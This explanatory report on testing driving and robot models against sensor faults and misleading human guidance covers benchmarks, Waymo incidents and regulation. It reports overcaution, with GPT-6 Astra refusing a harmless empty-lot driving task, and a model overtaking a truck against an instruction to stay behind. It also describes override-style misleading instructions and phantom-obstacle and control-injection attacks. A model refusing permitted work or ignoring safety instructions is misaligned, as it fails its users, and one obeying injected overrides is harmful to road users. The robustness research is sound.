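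LangAuto mixes misleading directions into ordinary routes and gives one overall driving score, which does not show how many of these directions a model rejected. Each misleading direction also lasts only one or two seconds, so a model that was slow to respond could pass without recognising that anything was wrong. That model would then fail if a person repeated the instruction.

*ICR-Drive* (Hamid, Cui and Liang, 2026) tested how wording affects LMDrive and a similar model, BEVDriver, by repeating the same LangAuto routes and changing only the directions. Some directions were reworded, misspelt or vague, while others contradicted the route, often with a claim of authority such as "Override: turn right instead." The table shows the models' CARLA driving scores out of 100.

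| Directions | LMDrive, short routes | BEVDriver, short routes | LMDrive, long routes | BEVDriver, long routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.4 | 70.2 | 35.6 | 48.9 |
| Reworded | 55.5 | 61.2 | 40.8 | 43.3 |
| Misspelt | 56.0 | 69.7 | 45.1 | 42.8 |
| Vague | 55.2 | 60.4 | 28.5 | 31.3 |
| Misleading | 36.8 | 37.7 | 31.2 | 34.7 |

Misleading directions roughly halved both models' scores on short routes. On long routes, LMDrive's score fell by only 4.4 points, but this is hard to interpret because spelling mistakes raised the score by 9.4 points. Harmless changes in wording could affect the model more than a direct contradiction.

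The lower scores mostly reflect unfinished routes. On short routes, misleading directions cut LMDrive's route completion from 75 to 46 per cent, while its penalties for collisions and violations increased much less. But a low score doesn't show that the model obeyed, because the misleading text replaced the correct direction. A model that refused to turn right would not have known to turn left.

Obeying also might not always have been wrong. Passengers change their minds, and "turn right instead" is a normal thing to say in a taxi. Whether the car should obey depends on who gave the instruction and whether that person may change the route, but the models received only text. Anyone can add the word "override", including someone trying to misdirect the car, so the word should not count as evidence of authority.

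### Tests of unsafe requests

In *SimLingo*, Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a driving model to reject dangerous instructions when actually driving, but to plan how to follow them when the plan would not be carried out. They took recorded moments from a simulator and calculated several possible futures for each, including some in which the car hit an object or drove onto the pavement. They labelled each instruction as safe or unsafe. When a switch in the model's input was on, the model planned any instructed manoeuvre, and when it was off, the model had to reject unsafe instructions.

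The main results cover only the first setting. With the switch on, SimLingo planned the requested movement about 73 per cent of the time, compared with less than 30 per cent for a version without this training. The model had therefore learned to connect words with movements, which it needs to do before it can recognise a dangerous request, but these results do not measure how often it refused such requests.

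*Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models follow instructions. It ran each scene twice with conflicting requests, such as turning left and going straight, when both were safe. Among the main models tested in CARLA, 93.2 per cent of successful runs came from scenes where the model failed the other request. In most cases, the model favoured one action and succeeded only when that action was requested.

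The researchers also gave seven systems six unsafe requests each, including parking in an occupied space, tailgating and cutting in dangerously. A system did the prohibited thing in only three of the 42 runs, but only 11 runs counted as safe and only five met the full standard for a correct response.

LMDrive did none of the six prohibited things and drove safely in five of the runs. But it completed only 12 per cent of ordinary requests and never managed both requests in a pair. It may have avoided the dangerous actions because instructions had little effect on its driving. The test by You and colleagues did not include a harmless version of each unsafe request, so it can't measure how often a system wrongly refuses.

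Ignoring an instruction is also dangerous when the instruction asks for caution. In another test, a model called Alpamayo 1.5 was following a slow truck, with instructions to stay behind it. The model overtook the truck, and its written output described completing the manoeuvre.

### Measuring both kinds of error

A car that refuses every request would reject all the unsafe ones, so a refusal rate is useful only alongside a rate of wrongful refusals. Qu and colleagues measured both. When a passenger speaks, their system estimates the probability that the words explicitly ask the car to hit something, harm someone or break a traffic law. It refuses the request if the probability is at least 80 per cent, holds it for clarification if between 20 and 80 per cent, and otherwise passes it on.

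They tested this on 138 commands in English and Chinese and compared Jev with three general-purpose language models. In the table, a blocked command is one that the system refused or held.

| Model | Unsafe commands blocked | Safe commands blocked | Borderline commands refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6-luna | 100% | 4.1% | 37% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 20% |
| Llama-3-8B | 87% | 1.0% | 0% |

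Jev made no mistakes on the clear cases, but these comprised only 23 unsafe commands and 105 safe ones. A system that missed one unsafe command in ten would still have about a 9 per cent chance of catching all 23. The unsafe commands also asked openly for dangerous actions, such as running a red light. A person trying to deceive the car would be more likely to make a harmless-sounding request at a dangerous moment.

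The check on words can't catch that, because "move to the left lane" is harmless until a car is approaching in that lane. Jev-AD's predictions are meant for these cases. In one test on recorded motorway traffic, a passenger asked for a lane change while a car was approaching at 18 m/s. The system predicted a collision, waited 1.5 seconds for the car to pass and then changed lane. Many instructions need only a delay like this to be safe to follow.

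The predictions reduced the share of drives with a collision from 26.0 to 2.4 per cent in the simulated merging tests, and from 48.2 to 2.8 per cent in recorded traffic. In that traffic, the learned model correctly flagged 93 per cent of dangerous actions but wrongly flagged 10 per cent of safe ones, so a vehicle using it would delay some reasonable requests.

These results depend on accurate sensing. The system received the true positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, and the researchers did not test it on a real car. They also note that its predictions include no measure of uncertainty and that it cannot detect when a situation is unlike its training data. If a blinded camera missed the approaching car, the system would predict a clear lane and accept the request.

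Neither check would necessarily have helped in Austin. The answer "No" contains no dangerous words, and a car can pass a school bus illegally without any collision in the next two seconds. To reject that answer, the software would have had to weigh it against its own evidence that the bus was signalling.

### When models refuse harmless requests

Wrongful refusals have also appeared on a real car. In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) connected general-purpose AI models to a Toyota Corolla and asked them to steer it slowly around a 127-metre course of cones in a parking lot. During development, some models, mainly OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, often refused to drive even though the lot was empty. After the researchers changed how they described the task and how the car's tools reported information, every model drove on every attempt. Astra was then the only model to finish the course.

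The physical risk had not changed, so the refusals seem to have depended more on how the task was presented than on its danger. Ramabadran and colleagues contrast them with *RoboHarm*, a 2026 test in which Astra refused only 2 of 100 harmful instructions to a robot arm. The two tests used different machines and prompts, so their results can't be combined into one error rate. But they show that the same model can refuse a harmless task and accept harmful ones, so making it generally more or less willing to refuse would improve one result and worsen the other.

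Evidence about outdoor robots is more limited. In *I Move Therefore I Learn*, a person guides the robot through tall grass that it had mistaken for a solid obstacle. The crossing is direct evidence that the robot's sensors were wrong. A single crossing is weaker evidence that the ground will hold next time, for example if the ground is soft and it has rained since. The robot could accept the person's guidance for that crossing and still approach the same ground slowly when it returns alone.

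## Has any method been tested against faulty sensors and bad guidance together?

Most of the experiments described so far disturb only the sensors or only the human guidance. A limited search of research preprints in December 2026 found no study that combined sensor faults with mistaken human guidance in a driverless car, or in any machine that learns from corrections or ratings. The search did not cover news reports or research on remote operators, so such a study may exist. The closest work was done in simulation. RAIL, a driving system, received false sensor readings while people could take over, and in other tests robot arms received disturbed images and garbled instructions.

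### How one fault can mislead both

A remote operator usually sees the road through the car's own cameras. In the invented case of the car behind a lorry, the low sun therefore hides the gap from both the car and the operator. If the operator's screen also marks the objects the car has detected, anything the software missed will be unmarked.

Suppose a serious sensor fault happens on one trip in 10,000, the car asks an operator for help each time, and operators give one wrong answer in 100. If the two errors are unrelated, both happen on one trip in a million. But if the fault also spoils the operator's video, and operators who see the spoiled video are wrong 30 per cent of the time, both happen on 30 trips in a million.

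These rates are invented, but they show why separate measurements can mislead. If operators answered one question on every trip, the spoiled videos would raise their overall error rate only from 1 to 1.003 per cent. A company could measure its sensors and its operators accurately and still underestimate how often both fail together by a factor of 30.

Sensor errors and operator errors can make each other worse even when they are unrelated. A car uses its sensors to reject an operator's wrong answer and uses the operator to overrule a false sensor reading, but neither safeguard works when both the sensors and the operator are wrong.

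In training, a false reading can spoil a good correction. Suppose the lidar falsely reports an obstacle 4 metres ahead. The supervisor sees that the road is clear, takes over and keeps driving. The learner stores the false reading with the supervisor's action, and may learn to keep driving when there is a real obstacle at that distance. A method that discounts bad corrections would probably keep this example, because the supervisor drove well.

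### How RAIL responds to danger

Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026) describe RAIL in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*. It learns from human takeovers, and it also watches for three warning signs while driving:

- **Steering mismatch.** The software compares how sharply the car planned to turn with how sharply it is turning. A large difference suggests that a fault or an attacker is affecting the steering.
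- **Time to collision.** This sign approaches 1 as the time left before hitting the nearest threat approaches zero.
- **Unusual lidar readings.** The software compares the latest 72 lidar distances with the pattern in clean data. The less likely the readings are, the higher the sign.

Each sign is a number between 0 and 1. With the weights used in the experiments, RAIL combines them as follows:

risk = 1 − (1 − 0.3 × steering) × (1 − 0.4 × collision) × (1 − 0.3 × lidar)

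Suppose a false obstacle appears 4 metres ahead of a car travelling at 22.8 km/h, RAIL's average speed in its tests. The car would reach it in 0.63 seconds. With an invented time scale of 3 seconds, the collision sign is e^(−0.63/3), or about 0.8. If the steering sign is 0.1 and the lidar sign is 0.6, the risk is 1 − 0.97 × 0.68 × 0.82, or 0.46. This is above RAIL's threshold of 0.3, so the software intervenes.

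Even if all three signs reach 1, the score is only 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.706, so it is better read as an index than as the probability of danger. If the lidar sign is 1 and the other two are 0, the score is exactly 0.3, which does not exceed the threshold. This could matter if an attack hid a real van instead of adding a false one, because the collision sign would stay low and RAIL would depend almost entirely on the lidar sign.

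The paper also leaves some doubt about how the software scales the signs. It describes the steering sign as near zero when the car follows its plan, but the formula uses a logistic curve, which normally gives 0.5 at that point. With that curve, every risk score would be at least 0.15. Wasif and colleagues report an average equal to that minimum, so their software probably uses a different scale.

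When the risk passes the threshold, RAIL chooses a "shield", such as limiting the steering, braking or capping the speed. It then blends the shield's action with the policy's:

action = (1 − α) × policy's action + α × shield's action

Here α rises from 0 towards 1 as the risk grows. If the policy's command is to accelerate at 1 m/s², the shield's is to brake at 4 m/s² and α is 0.6, the car brakes at 2 m/s². RAIL smooths the risk score and limits how quickly its response can change, which avoids sudden jerks but could delay the response.

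RAIL learns which shield to use for each combination of signs. It counts a choice as successful if nobody takes over within a set time, and subtracts a small penalty for large changes to the policy's action. It penalises the driving policy for takeovers and safety violations, and gives it a small reward for staying at low risk. During training, it replays takeovers most often, then near misses with a high risk score.

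All of this assumes that people take over at the right time and drive well when they do. If glare hides a danger from the supervisor, they may not take over, and RAIL will count the shield's choice as a success. If the supervisor takes over needlessly, RAIL will count a good choice as a failure and replay that mislabeled choice more often than ordinary driving. People can also override the shields at any time, so the shields offer no protection against a wrong override.

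### What RAIL's tests found

Wasif and colleagues tested two attacks in the MetaDrive simulator. Each lasted 5 seconds and repeated every 30 seconds. In the phantom-obstacle attack, they replaced some lidar distances with those of a rigid object 4 metres ahead. In the control-injection attack, they altered the policy's steering or acceleration by up to half its full range, which is about 10 degrees for steering.

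The table compares RAIL with PPO, HACO and HAIM. HAIM is an earlier method by Huang and colleagues that also learns from takeovers. "Success" means the car reached the goal without colliding or leaving the road, and "crash" means the drive ended because the car collided or left the road.

| Method | Phantom: success | Phantom: human takeover | Phantom: crash | Injection: success | Injection: human takeover | Injection: crash |
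|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 49% | 21% | 23% | 23% | 85% | 62% |
| HACO | 74% | 24% | 29% | 58% | 90% | 75% |
| HAIM | 77% | 17% | 20% | 62% | 74% | 65% |
| RAIL | 80% | 3% | 11% | 68% | 37% | 34% |

RAIL's success rate was only 3 percentage points higher than HAIM's with phantom obstacles and 6 points higher with control injection. Its larger advantage was that people took over much less often. That is useful if the people are busy or unreliable, but the experiment did not test those conditions.

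Some of the success and crash rates are hard to reconcile. A drive counts as a success only if it reaches the goal without a crash, so the two rates should add up to no more than 100 per cent. Under control injection, they add up to 133 per cent for HACO, 127 for HAIM and 102 for RAIL, and with phantom obstacles they add up to 103 for HACO. The stated definitions don't explain this. The researchers may have calculated the two rates from different sets of drives, in which case the table is a poor guide to how often RAIL would crash.

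The attacks also suited RAIL's design. The control-injection attack changed the command before it reached the shields, so they had a chance to correct it. An attacker who changed it afterwards would bypass them. Braking for a phantom obstacle is a mistake, but it counts against the car only if it causes a crash or stops the car from reaching its goal. RAIL's results are therefore weak evidence of how it would handle an attack that hides a real obstacle, where the danger is failing to brake.

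In normal driving, RAIL and HAIM performed almost equally well. Both succeeded in 85 per cent of test drives, and RAIL averaged 0.75 safety violations per drive to HAIM's 0.76. RAIL's average reward was 361 and HAIM's was 354, but RAIL's results varied by 23 points between training runs. In the CARLA simulator, RAIL succeeded in 41 per cent of drives and HAIM in 38 per cent, but RAIL had more violations, 12.38 compared with 11.25. The researchers did not report any tests with attacks in CARLA.

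RAIL was also tested with its warning signs removed one at a time. Without the collision sign, success in MetaDrive fell from 85 to 67 per cent, while removing the lidar sign lowered it only to 83 per cent. These appear to be tests of normal driving, so they don't show how much the lidar sign helps when the lidar is under attack.

RAIL's experiment combined false sensor readings with human help of unknown quality, but it did not test bad human guidance. The paper doesn't describe the people who took over, and the experiment didn't vary their skill or give them a faulty view of the road.

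Huang and colleagues varied the supervisors' skill in their tests of PE-RLHF but did not set out to test sensor errors. The method falls back on a traffic model that depends on the distance to the car ahead. In the earlier example of two cars travelling at 15 m/s, the model would brake the rear car at about 4 m/s² if the gap was 20 metres. If a faulty lidar reported that gap as 40 metres, the car would hold its speed.

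The same reading could also make PE-RLHF reject a good correction. Suppose a supervisor sees the short gap and brakes. Braking looks unnecessary in the software's value estimates because they depend on the faulty lidar. The software may therefore replace the supervisor's action with the traffic model's.

### The closest tests of both errors

Some recent experiments on robot arms come closer to testing both errors together. In *STRONG-VLA*, Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They trained the models first on disturbed instructions, then on disturbed images, making both gradually harder, and finally on clean examples.

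The table shows how often three trained models completed simulated tasks when the researchers added gibberish to the end of the instruction, covered random parts of the image, or did both.

| Disturbance | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.25% | 95.75% | 92.50% |
| Gibberish | 65.25% | 96.50% | 88.75% |
| Covered image | 39.75% | 95.25% | 92.25% |
| Both | 32.75% | 97.75% | 84.50% |

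With both disturbances present, the training raised OpenVLA's success rate from 6 to 32.75 per cent and π0's from 39.75 to 84.5 per cent. For both models, the combined result was 4 or 5 points lower than it would be if the two effects were unrelated, but a difference this small could be due to chance.

OpenVLA performed worse when the added text tried to override the instruction. These attempts did little harm when the image was clear, leaving success at 66 to 70 per cent. When part of the image was also covered, success fell to 28.5 per cent, 11 points lower than with the covered image alone. Testing the instructions only with clear images would have missed most of this effect.

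The bad instructions in this test are quite different from an operator's mistakes. The models had to ignore gibberish or an override and carry out the original instruction, whereas an operator's wrong "go" may be clear, plausible and the only instruction the car receives. The models also did not learn from takeovers or ratings. Xie and colleagues also ran ten trials per condition on a real robot arm, but with only one disturbance at a time.

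Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *RoboDriveVLM*, tested driving models on recorded drives with six kinds of sensor disturbance and five kinds of disturbed instruction, including a driver's command that conflicted with the scene. Artificial darkness raised the collision rate of their own model's planned paths from 0.14 to 0.25 per cent, and drivers' commands raised it to 0.23 per cent. They did not test the two together, although they had prepared both for the same dataset.

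A vehicle or robot can also handle one kind of error well and the other badly. *NavTrust* (Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) tested two navigation models on a real robot in a laboratory. ETPNav reached its goal when some camera images went black but failed when words were missing from the instruction, and Uni-NaVid did the reverse. The trial was small, and it tested each problem separately, so it doesn't show how either model would handle both at once.

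Jiang and colleagues tried a separate remedy for each problem. They trained ETPNav on disturbed images and used a language model to remove misleading text and simplify instructions before the robot received them. Like Jev's check on words, the language model can't catch an ordinary instruction given at a dangerous moment.

Robustness to bad images may not protect a robot from bad instructions. *RobustVLA* (2025) tested robot models with 17 disturbances to their images, instructions, surroundings and movements. Models trained to handle disturbed images were no more robust to the other kinds of disturbance. Apparent robustness to bad instructions can also be misleading, because *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) found evidence that such models rely on their instructions less than expected.

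Other driving studies tested faulty sensors or bad guidance, but not both. *Lost in Fog* (2026) disturbed a driving model's camera images, while Hamid and colleagues changed only the instructions. *PriorEye* (2026) tested faults in a car's cameras and in stored images of the places it drives through, but not in human guidance.

### What separate tests can miss

A combined test should use the same situations as the separate tests. If its situations are harder, the car may do worse even when the errors don't make each other worse. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (Sawada and Kasahara, 2026) tested six robot-arm models this way. It disturbed the camera position, lighting, robot's starting pose, image quality, movements and instruction wording, first separately and then all together. Each model faced the same 400 situations under every condition, at three levels of severity.

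At medium severity, OpenVLA-OFT passed all six separate tests but failed the combined one in 13.5 per cent of situations. In another 13.75 per cent, it failed at least one separate test but passed the combined one. Because these shares were nearly equal, its overall success rate in the combined test was almost the same as the share of situations in which it passed every separate test, even though the individual results differed in more than a quarter of situations.

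At the mildest level, a model called VLA-JEPA failed 13 per cent of the combined tests. In three quarters of those failures, the model had passed all six separate tests, so checking each disturbance separately would have given no warning of these failures.

Some of the changes may be due to chance, because VLA-JEPA and two other models choose their movements partly at random. A robot that failed 5 per cent of all tests purely by chance would pass all six separate tests in only 74 per cent of situations, and its separate and combined results would disagree about 29 per cent of the time. Sawada and Kasahara found similar rates when they repeated their tests, but chance alone would also produce similar rates each time. To rule out chance, researchers would need to run each situation several times under each condition.

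The study also doesn't show the combined effect of a faulty sensor and a bad instruction. The reworded instructions kept their original meaning, and the combined test included all six disturbances, so it can't isolate the effect of any two.

### The missing experiment

The scenario of the car behind the lorry could serve as a test. A simulator would place debris in the gap or leave it empty, then add a lidar fault, glare or neither.

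| Gap | Sensor fault | Correct answer | What the operator's video shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debris | None | Wait | Debris |
| Debris | Lidar misses the debris | Wait | Debris |
| Debris | Glare | Wait | Little or nothing |
| Empty | None | Go | An empty gap |
| Empty | Lidar adds an obstacle | Go | An empty gap |
| Empty | Glare | Go | Little or nothing |

Researchers would test the car on each row with a correct answer, a wrong answer and answers from real operators. The operators would watch the video the car would send, including the glare. Their answers would show how much a shared fault raises the human error rate, which was assumed to be 30 per cent in the earlier calculation. Researchers could collect these answers once and replay them for every driving method they tested. They should also replay each operator's delay, because the gap may have changed by the time the answer arrives.

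With 400 drives for each combination, the experiment would need 7,200 drives per method. Sawada and Kasahara ran 8,400 disturbed tests for each of their models, so this is practical in a simulator.

Suppose a car acts correctly in 95 per cent of drives with a lidar fault and a correct human answer, and in 90 per cent with working sensors and a wrong answer. If the two effects were unrelated, it would act correctly in about 86 per cent of drives with both errors. If it did so in only 60 per cent, the errors would be making each other worse. For deliberate attacks, researchers should also report the worst combination, such as debris hidden from the lidar together with a false "go".

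The results should count collisions and needless waits separately. To detect a car that rejects all advice, the test needs cases where the car's sensors are wrong and the operator is right.

Another experiment could introduce both errors during training. One group of skilled supervisors and one group of novices would see the true road, while a second group of skilled supervisors would see only the car's camera images. Each group would train the policy with and without sensor faults. RAIL trained for 30,000 steps at ten steps a second, or 50 minutes of simulated driving, so five training runs for each of the six combinations would take 25 hours.

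The policies would then drive without their supervisors, both with working sensors and with the faults from training. If a policy learned to ignore real obstacles because its supervisors had correctly driven through false ones, it would drive worse even with working sensors. Comparing the two groups of skilled supervisors would show how much harm comes from supervisors seeing the same faulty sensor data as the car.

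## What would it take to verify such robustness?

The experiment with the car behind the lorry would show how sensor faults and wrong answers combine in a simulator. Before putting a car on the street, a company would also need to know whether the simulated glare, debris and operators resemble real ones. Engineers use several kinds of evidence, and each leaves a different question unanswered.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it cannot show |
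|---|---|---|
| Mathematical bound | No error within a stated limit can cause a given failure | Whether real errors stay within the limit |
| Simulation | How often the car fails in scenes too dangerous or rare to stage | Whether the simulated scenes match real ones |
| Replayed logs | How new software interprets real sensor data | How other road users would have reacted to a different action |
| Fault injection on a closed track | How the whole vehicle responds to a chosen fault | How often that fault happens in service |
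| Supervised road trials | How the car copes with real traffic and weather | What would have happened if the supervisor had not taken over |
| Fleet records | How often reported harm happened in service | How many dangerous mistakes ended harmlessly and unreported |

Of the evidence in the table, only a mathematical bound covers errors that nobody has tested. In the earlier braking example, a car at 15 m/s that brakes at a reading of 22.25 metres stops in time for every range error of up to 2 metres. But the calculation assumes that the car can brake at 6 m/s². On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², the same car with a 2-metre error hits the obstacle at nearly 9 m/s.

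Replay is most useful for testing a single decision. Waymo could feed the recording of the Austin school bus into new software, keep the remote agent's wrong "No", and check whether the car still decides to move. Once the new software acts differently from the recorded car, the rest of the recording no longer reliably shows what would happen next. This is probably one reason recorded results predicted live driving so poorly in the tests by Lambertenghi and colleagues.

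When a test driver takes over during a supervised trial, engineers can't observe what would have happened otherwise, which is what they most want to know. They can simulate it, but a company could then dismiss its failures by using a simulator that underestimates the danger. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the state's testing rules, therefore requires companies to report every system failure that makes a test driver take over, regardless of what their simulations predict.

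### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose a car fails a certain test with probability *p*, and each trial is independent. The chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a car completes n trials without a failure, the "rule of three" puts the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate at about 3/n. After 300 clean trials, the bound is 1 per cent, because a car that failed 1 per cent of the time would get through all 300 only about 5 per cent of the time. A claim of "below 0.1 per cent" needs 3,000 clean trials. A single failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6 per cent, and a company would then need about 470 trials in total, with no second failure, to support "below 1 per cent".

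A perfect test record can make a car seem more reliable than it is. A car that fails on average once in 1,000 trials has a 74 per cent chance of passing 300 in a row.

The trials also have to be independent. If 300 identical cars pass the same roadworks on the same night, the result is closer to one trial than to 300, because they all met the same layout of cones. A company also cannot fix its software after each failure and repeat the same 300 tests until it passes them all, because by then it has fitted the software to the tests.

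Independent trials are harder to obtain when the errors are in human feedback, because a bad correction or rating affects the whole policy. In a test of whether a training method withstands bad teaching, each training run therefore counts as one trial, however many test drives follow. Huang and colleagues averaged three training runs for each result in their experiments with novice supervisors. Even if all three policies had been faultless, the upper bound on the share of training runs that produce a bad policy would be 63 per cent. (This figure comes from the exact equation, because the 3/*n* shortcut fails for such small numbers.) Five clean runs would lower the bound only to 45 per cent.

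Each type of condition multiplies the number of trials needed. With 20 sensor faults, five kinds of wrong instruction and ten road situations, there are 1,000 combinations, and 3,000 trials of each makes 3 million. At ten minutes per trial, these would take 57 years of nonstop testing on a single track. Simulation can handle this many trials, and the track is better used to repeat a sample of them and check that the results agree.

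### Why road mileage is a weak test

Most of the miles a car drives are ordinary driving. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so a company's cars would need to drive nearly 300 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate is no higher. Those miles could still include very few serious sensor faults.

Combined errors are rarer still. In the earlier invented example, a serious sensor fault and a wrong answer from the operator coincided on 30 trips in a million. A fleet would have to make 10 million trips to encounter that combination 300 times, and even a perfect record would support only a claim that the failure rate in such cases is below 1 per cent.

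The software would change long before then. Suppose 3,000 cars each drive 100 miles a day, the company updates its software every month, and a certain fault happens once in a million miles. Each version would encounter the fault about nine times. If it handled all nine safely, the upper bound on its failure rate would still be 28 per cent. The company can carry over evidence from earlier versions only if it can show that the update did not affect how the car responds to the fault. This is difficult with a large neural network because training for one situation can alter behaviour in another.

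The same arithmetic applies to California's entry requirement. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets a minimum of 50,000 test miles for light vehicles at each stage, first with a safety driver and then without one. If a car drove that far without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate would be one per 16,700 miles, a little more than many Americans drive in a year. The minimum can catch a car that is plainly unready, but meeting it provides almost no evidence about rare faults.

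### Injecting the right faults

Engineers can cause faults deliberately, a method called fault injection, instead of waiting for them to occur in normal driving. In a few weeks they can run 300 tests in which they switch off a lidar, smear mud on a lens or delay the data. These tests only measure how the car handles the faults the engineers chose, which may not be the right ones to test.

Suppose that 30 per cent of real lidar faults are a complete loss of signal and 70 per cent are a dirty window, and that the car fails after 0.1 per cent of complete losses and 20 per cent of dirty windows. A test that only unplugs the lidar would measure a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, but the real rate is 14 per cent. Such a large difference between the two faults is plausible, because an unplugged sensor is easy to detect, and Essl and colleagues' object detector performed far better with missing cameras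 than with badly fogged ones.

Where engineers inject the fault also matters. If they change the distance readings just before the driving policy receives them, as in many of the experiments described earlier, the test bypasses the sensor, its self-checks and the software that combines its readings with those of other sensors. The test may then miss failures in those parts, or include faults that those parts would have caught.

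Injected human errors need the same care, so the experiment with the car behind the lorry would include answers from real operators. For sensor faults, the closest equivalent is recordings from cars in service. The faults companies have already recorded are the common ones, so engineers still have to invent the rare ones and think like an attacker to devise the deliberate ones.

### A fix that did not hold

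Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones in 2026 shows how hard it is to verify a repair. The company's own account, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes six events on 11 and 19 April in which its cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and entered planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had changed its operations to improve how its cars recognised and responded to closures.

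On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones and into lanes with active construction. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, a passenger who rode in May described his car speeding up among construction signs and flashing lights.

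Waymo stopped its freeway service again and recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles. The update was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered a zone, so the remedy relied partly on human guidance. It began sending out the update on 16 June and returning to freeways on 25 June. The recall report includes no test results, so outsiders can't tell how many closures the new software had handled before the cars began to return.

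The incursions resumed in the autumn. According to AutoSpies, Waymo's later recall filing lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In the best-known incidents, three cars drove into a construction zone on 5 November, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

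On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere else. Waymo filed a new recall on 19 November, but The Straits Times reported that the company was still working on the remedy.

The June update may still have helped. Waymo reported at least 13 incursions in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. If its cars met three times as many closures in the autumn, the failure rate fell by more than two thirds, but if they met the same number, it barely changed. Waymo has not published how many closures its cars passed correctly, so we can't tell from these counts whether the update helped.

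The incursions also came in clusters: five in one day in April, seven in May and three on 5 November. Clusters are to be expected when many cars run the same software and meet the same cones. Quiet weeks therefore make a fix look better than it is, because the fleet may not have met the kind of closure where the fix fails.

To support a claim that the next fix fails at fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without a failure, at closures that differ in layout, lighting and signs. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, though California's ban covers testing of its driverless vehicles there. These tests could provide some of the encounters if Waymo counts a failure each time a specialist takes over from a car that was about to enter a closed lane.

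### Why a good crash record can also be true

Waymo says that its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes and 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The figures depend on which human driving Waymo uses for comparison. Even if they are accurate, California's decision to ban Waymo from its freeways could still be right.

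A robotaxi fleet can have a good overall crash record and still be dangerous in rare situations. Suppose human drivers have 400 injury crashes in 100 million miles and robotaxis have 72, which is 82 per cent fewer. Suppose the robotaxis also enter 20 construction zones over that distance, each time with a 10 per cent chance of injuring someone. That adds two injury crashes on average, so the improvement falls only to 81.5 per cent, even though a one-in-ten chance of injury is an intolerable risk for the people working in those zones.

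The incursions did not affect the record, because Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from them. The record mostly covers driving on city streets, since freeways are a small part of Waymo's service and were available in only five of its 15 metropolitan areas before the ban.

The two judgements use different tests. An injury rate measures harm that has already happened, averaged over all driving. California's rules define an "imminent hazard" as a condition with a substantial likelihood of severe injury if the state waits for its investigation to finish, so the DMV did not have to wait for a crash before acting. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) shows that crash counts and crash rates can move in opposite directions. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year as it added cars, while its crash rate per million miles was falling.

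### What the rules require

California's regulations, adopted on 28 April 2026, are the most detailed in the United States. A company must submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. For driverless vehicles, it must cover the data that remote staff receive, the average and maximum delay, and the tests showing that the system still works with that delay.

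Rules on sensor faults mostly cover what the car does after it has failed. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to describe how its vehicle comes to a controlled stop after a dangerous system failure and, where practicable, moves away from traffic first. The company must also certify that the vehicle meets industry standards for resisting cyber-attacks and false control commands. The article does not list the sensor faults a car must withstand or set a pass rate.

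Remote assistants must pass training for each type of request they answer, hold a driving licence and be able to bring the car to a controlled stop. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the DMV first proposed requiring permits for both remote assistants and remote drivers, but kept the requirement only for drivers. The rules for assistants set no maximum delay or error rate, and they do not require the car to check an answer before acting on it.

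Software updates also get little scrutiny in advance. A company that wants to add a new type of road or raise its top speed by more than 15 mph needs fresh approval and, for most cars, another 25,000 test miles. An update that rewrites how the car responds to construction zones is not on the list of changes that need approval. The DMV does review the repair after it restricts a company, but the rules do not specify how much data the company must provide to satisfy the department.

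The United Nations adopted its first global rules for driverless systems on 24 June 2026, in two parallel texts. One is Global Technical Regulation No. 26, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), and the other is UN Regulation No. 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the proposal for the Global Technical Regulation, under which manufacturers must run a safety management system, document a safety case, test virtually and on tracks and real roads, and monitor their vehicles after release. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* adds that the tests must meet credibility criteria, which matters most for simulation.

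A UN official expects the rules to take effect in January 2027. They will not bind American robotaxi companies directly, because the United States would first have to write them into its own vehicle standards. The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the rules but warned in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

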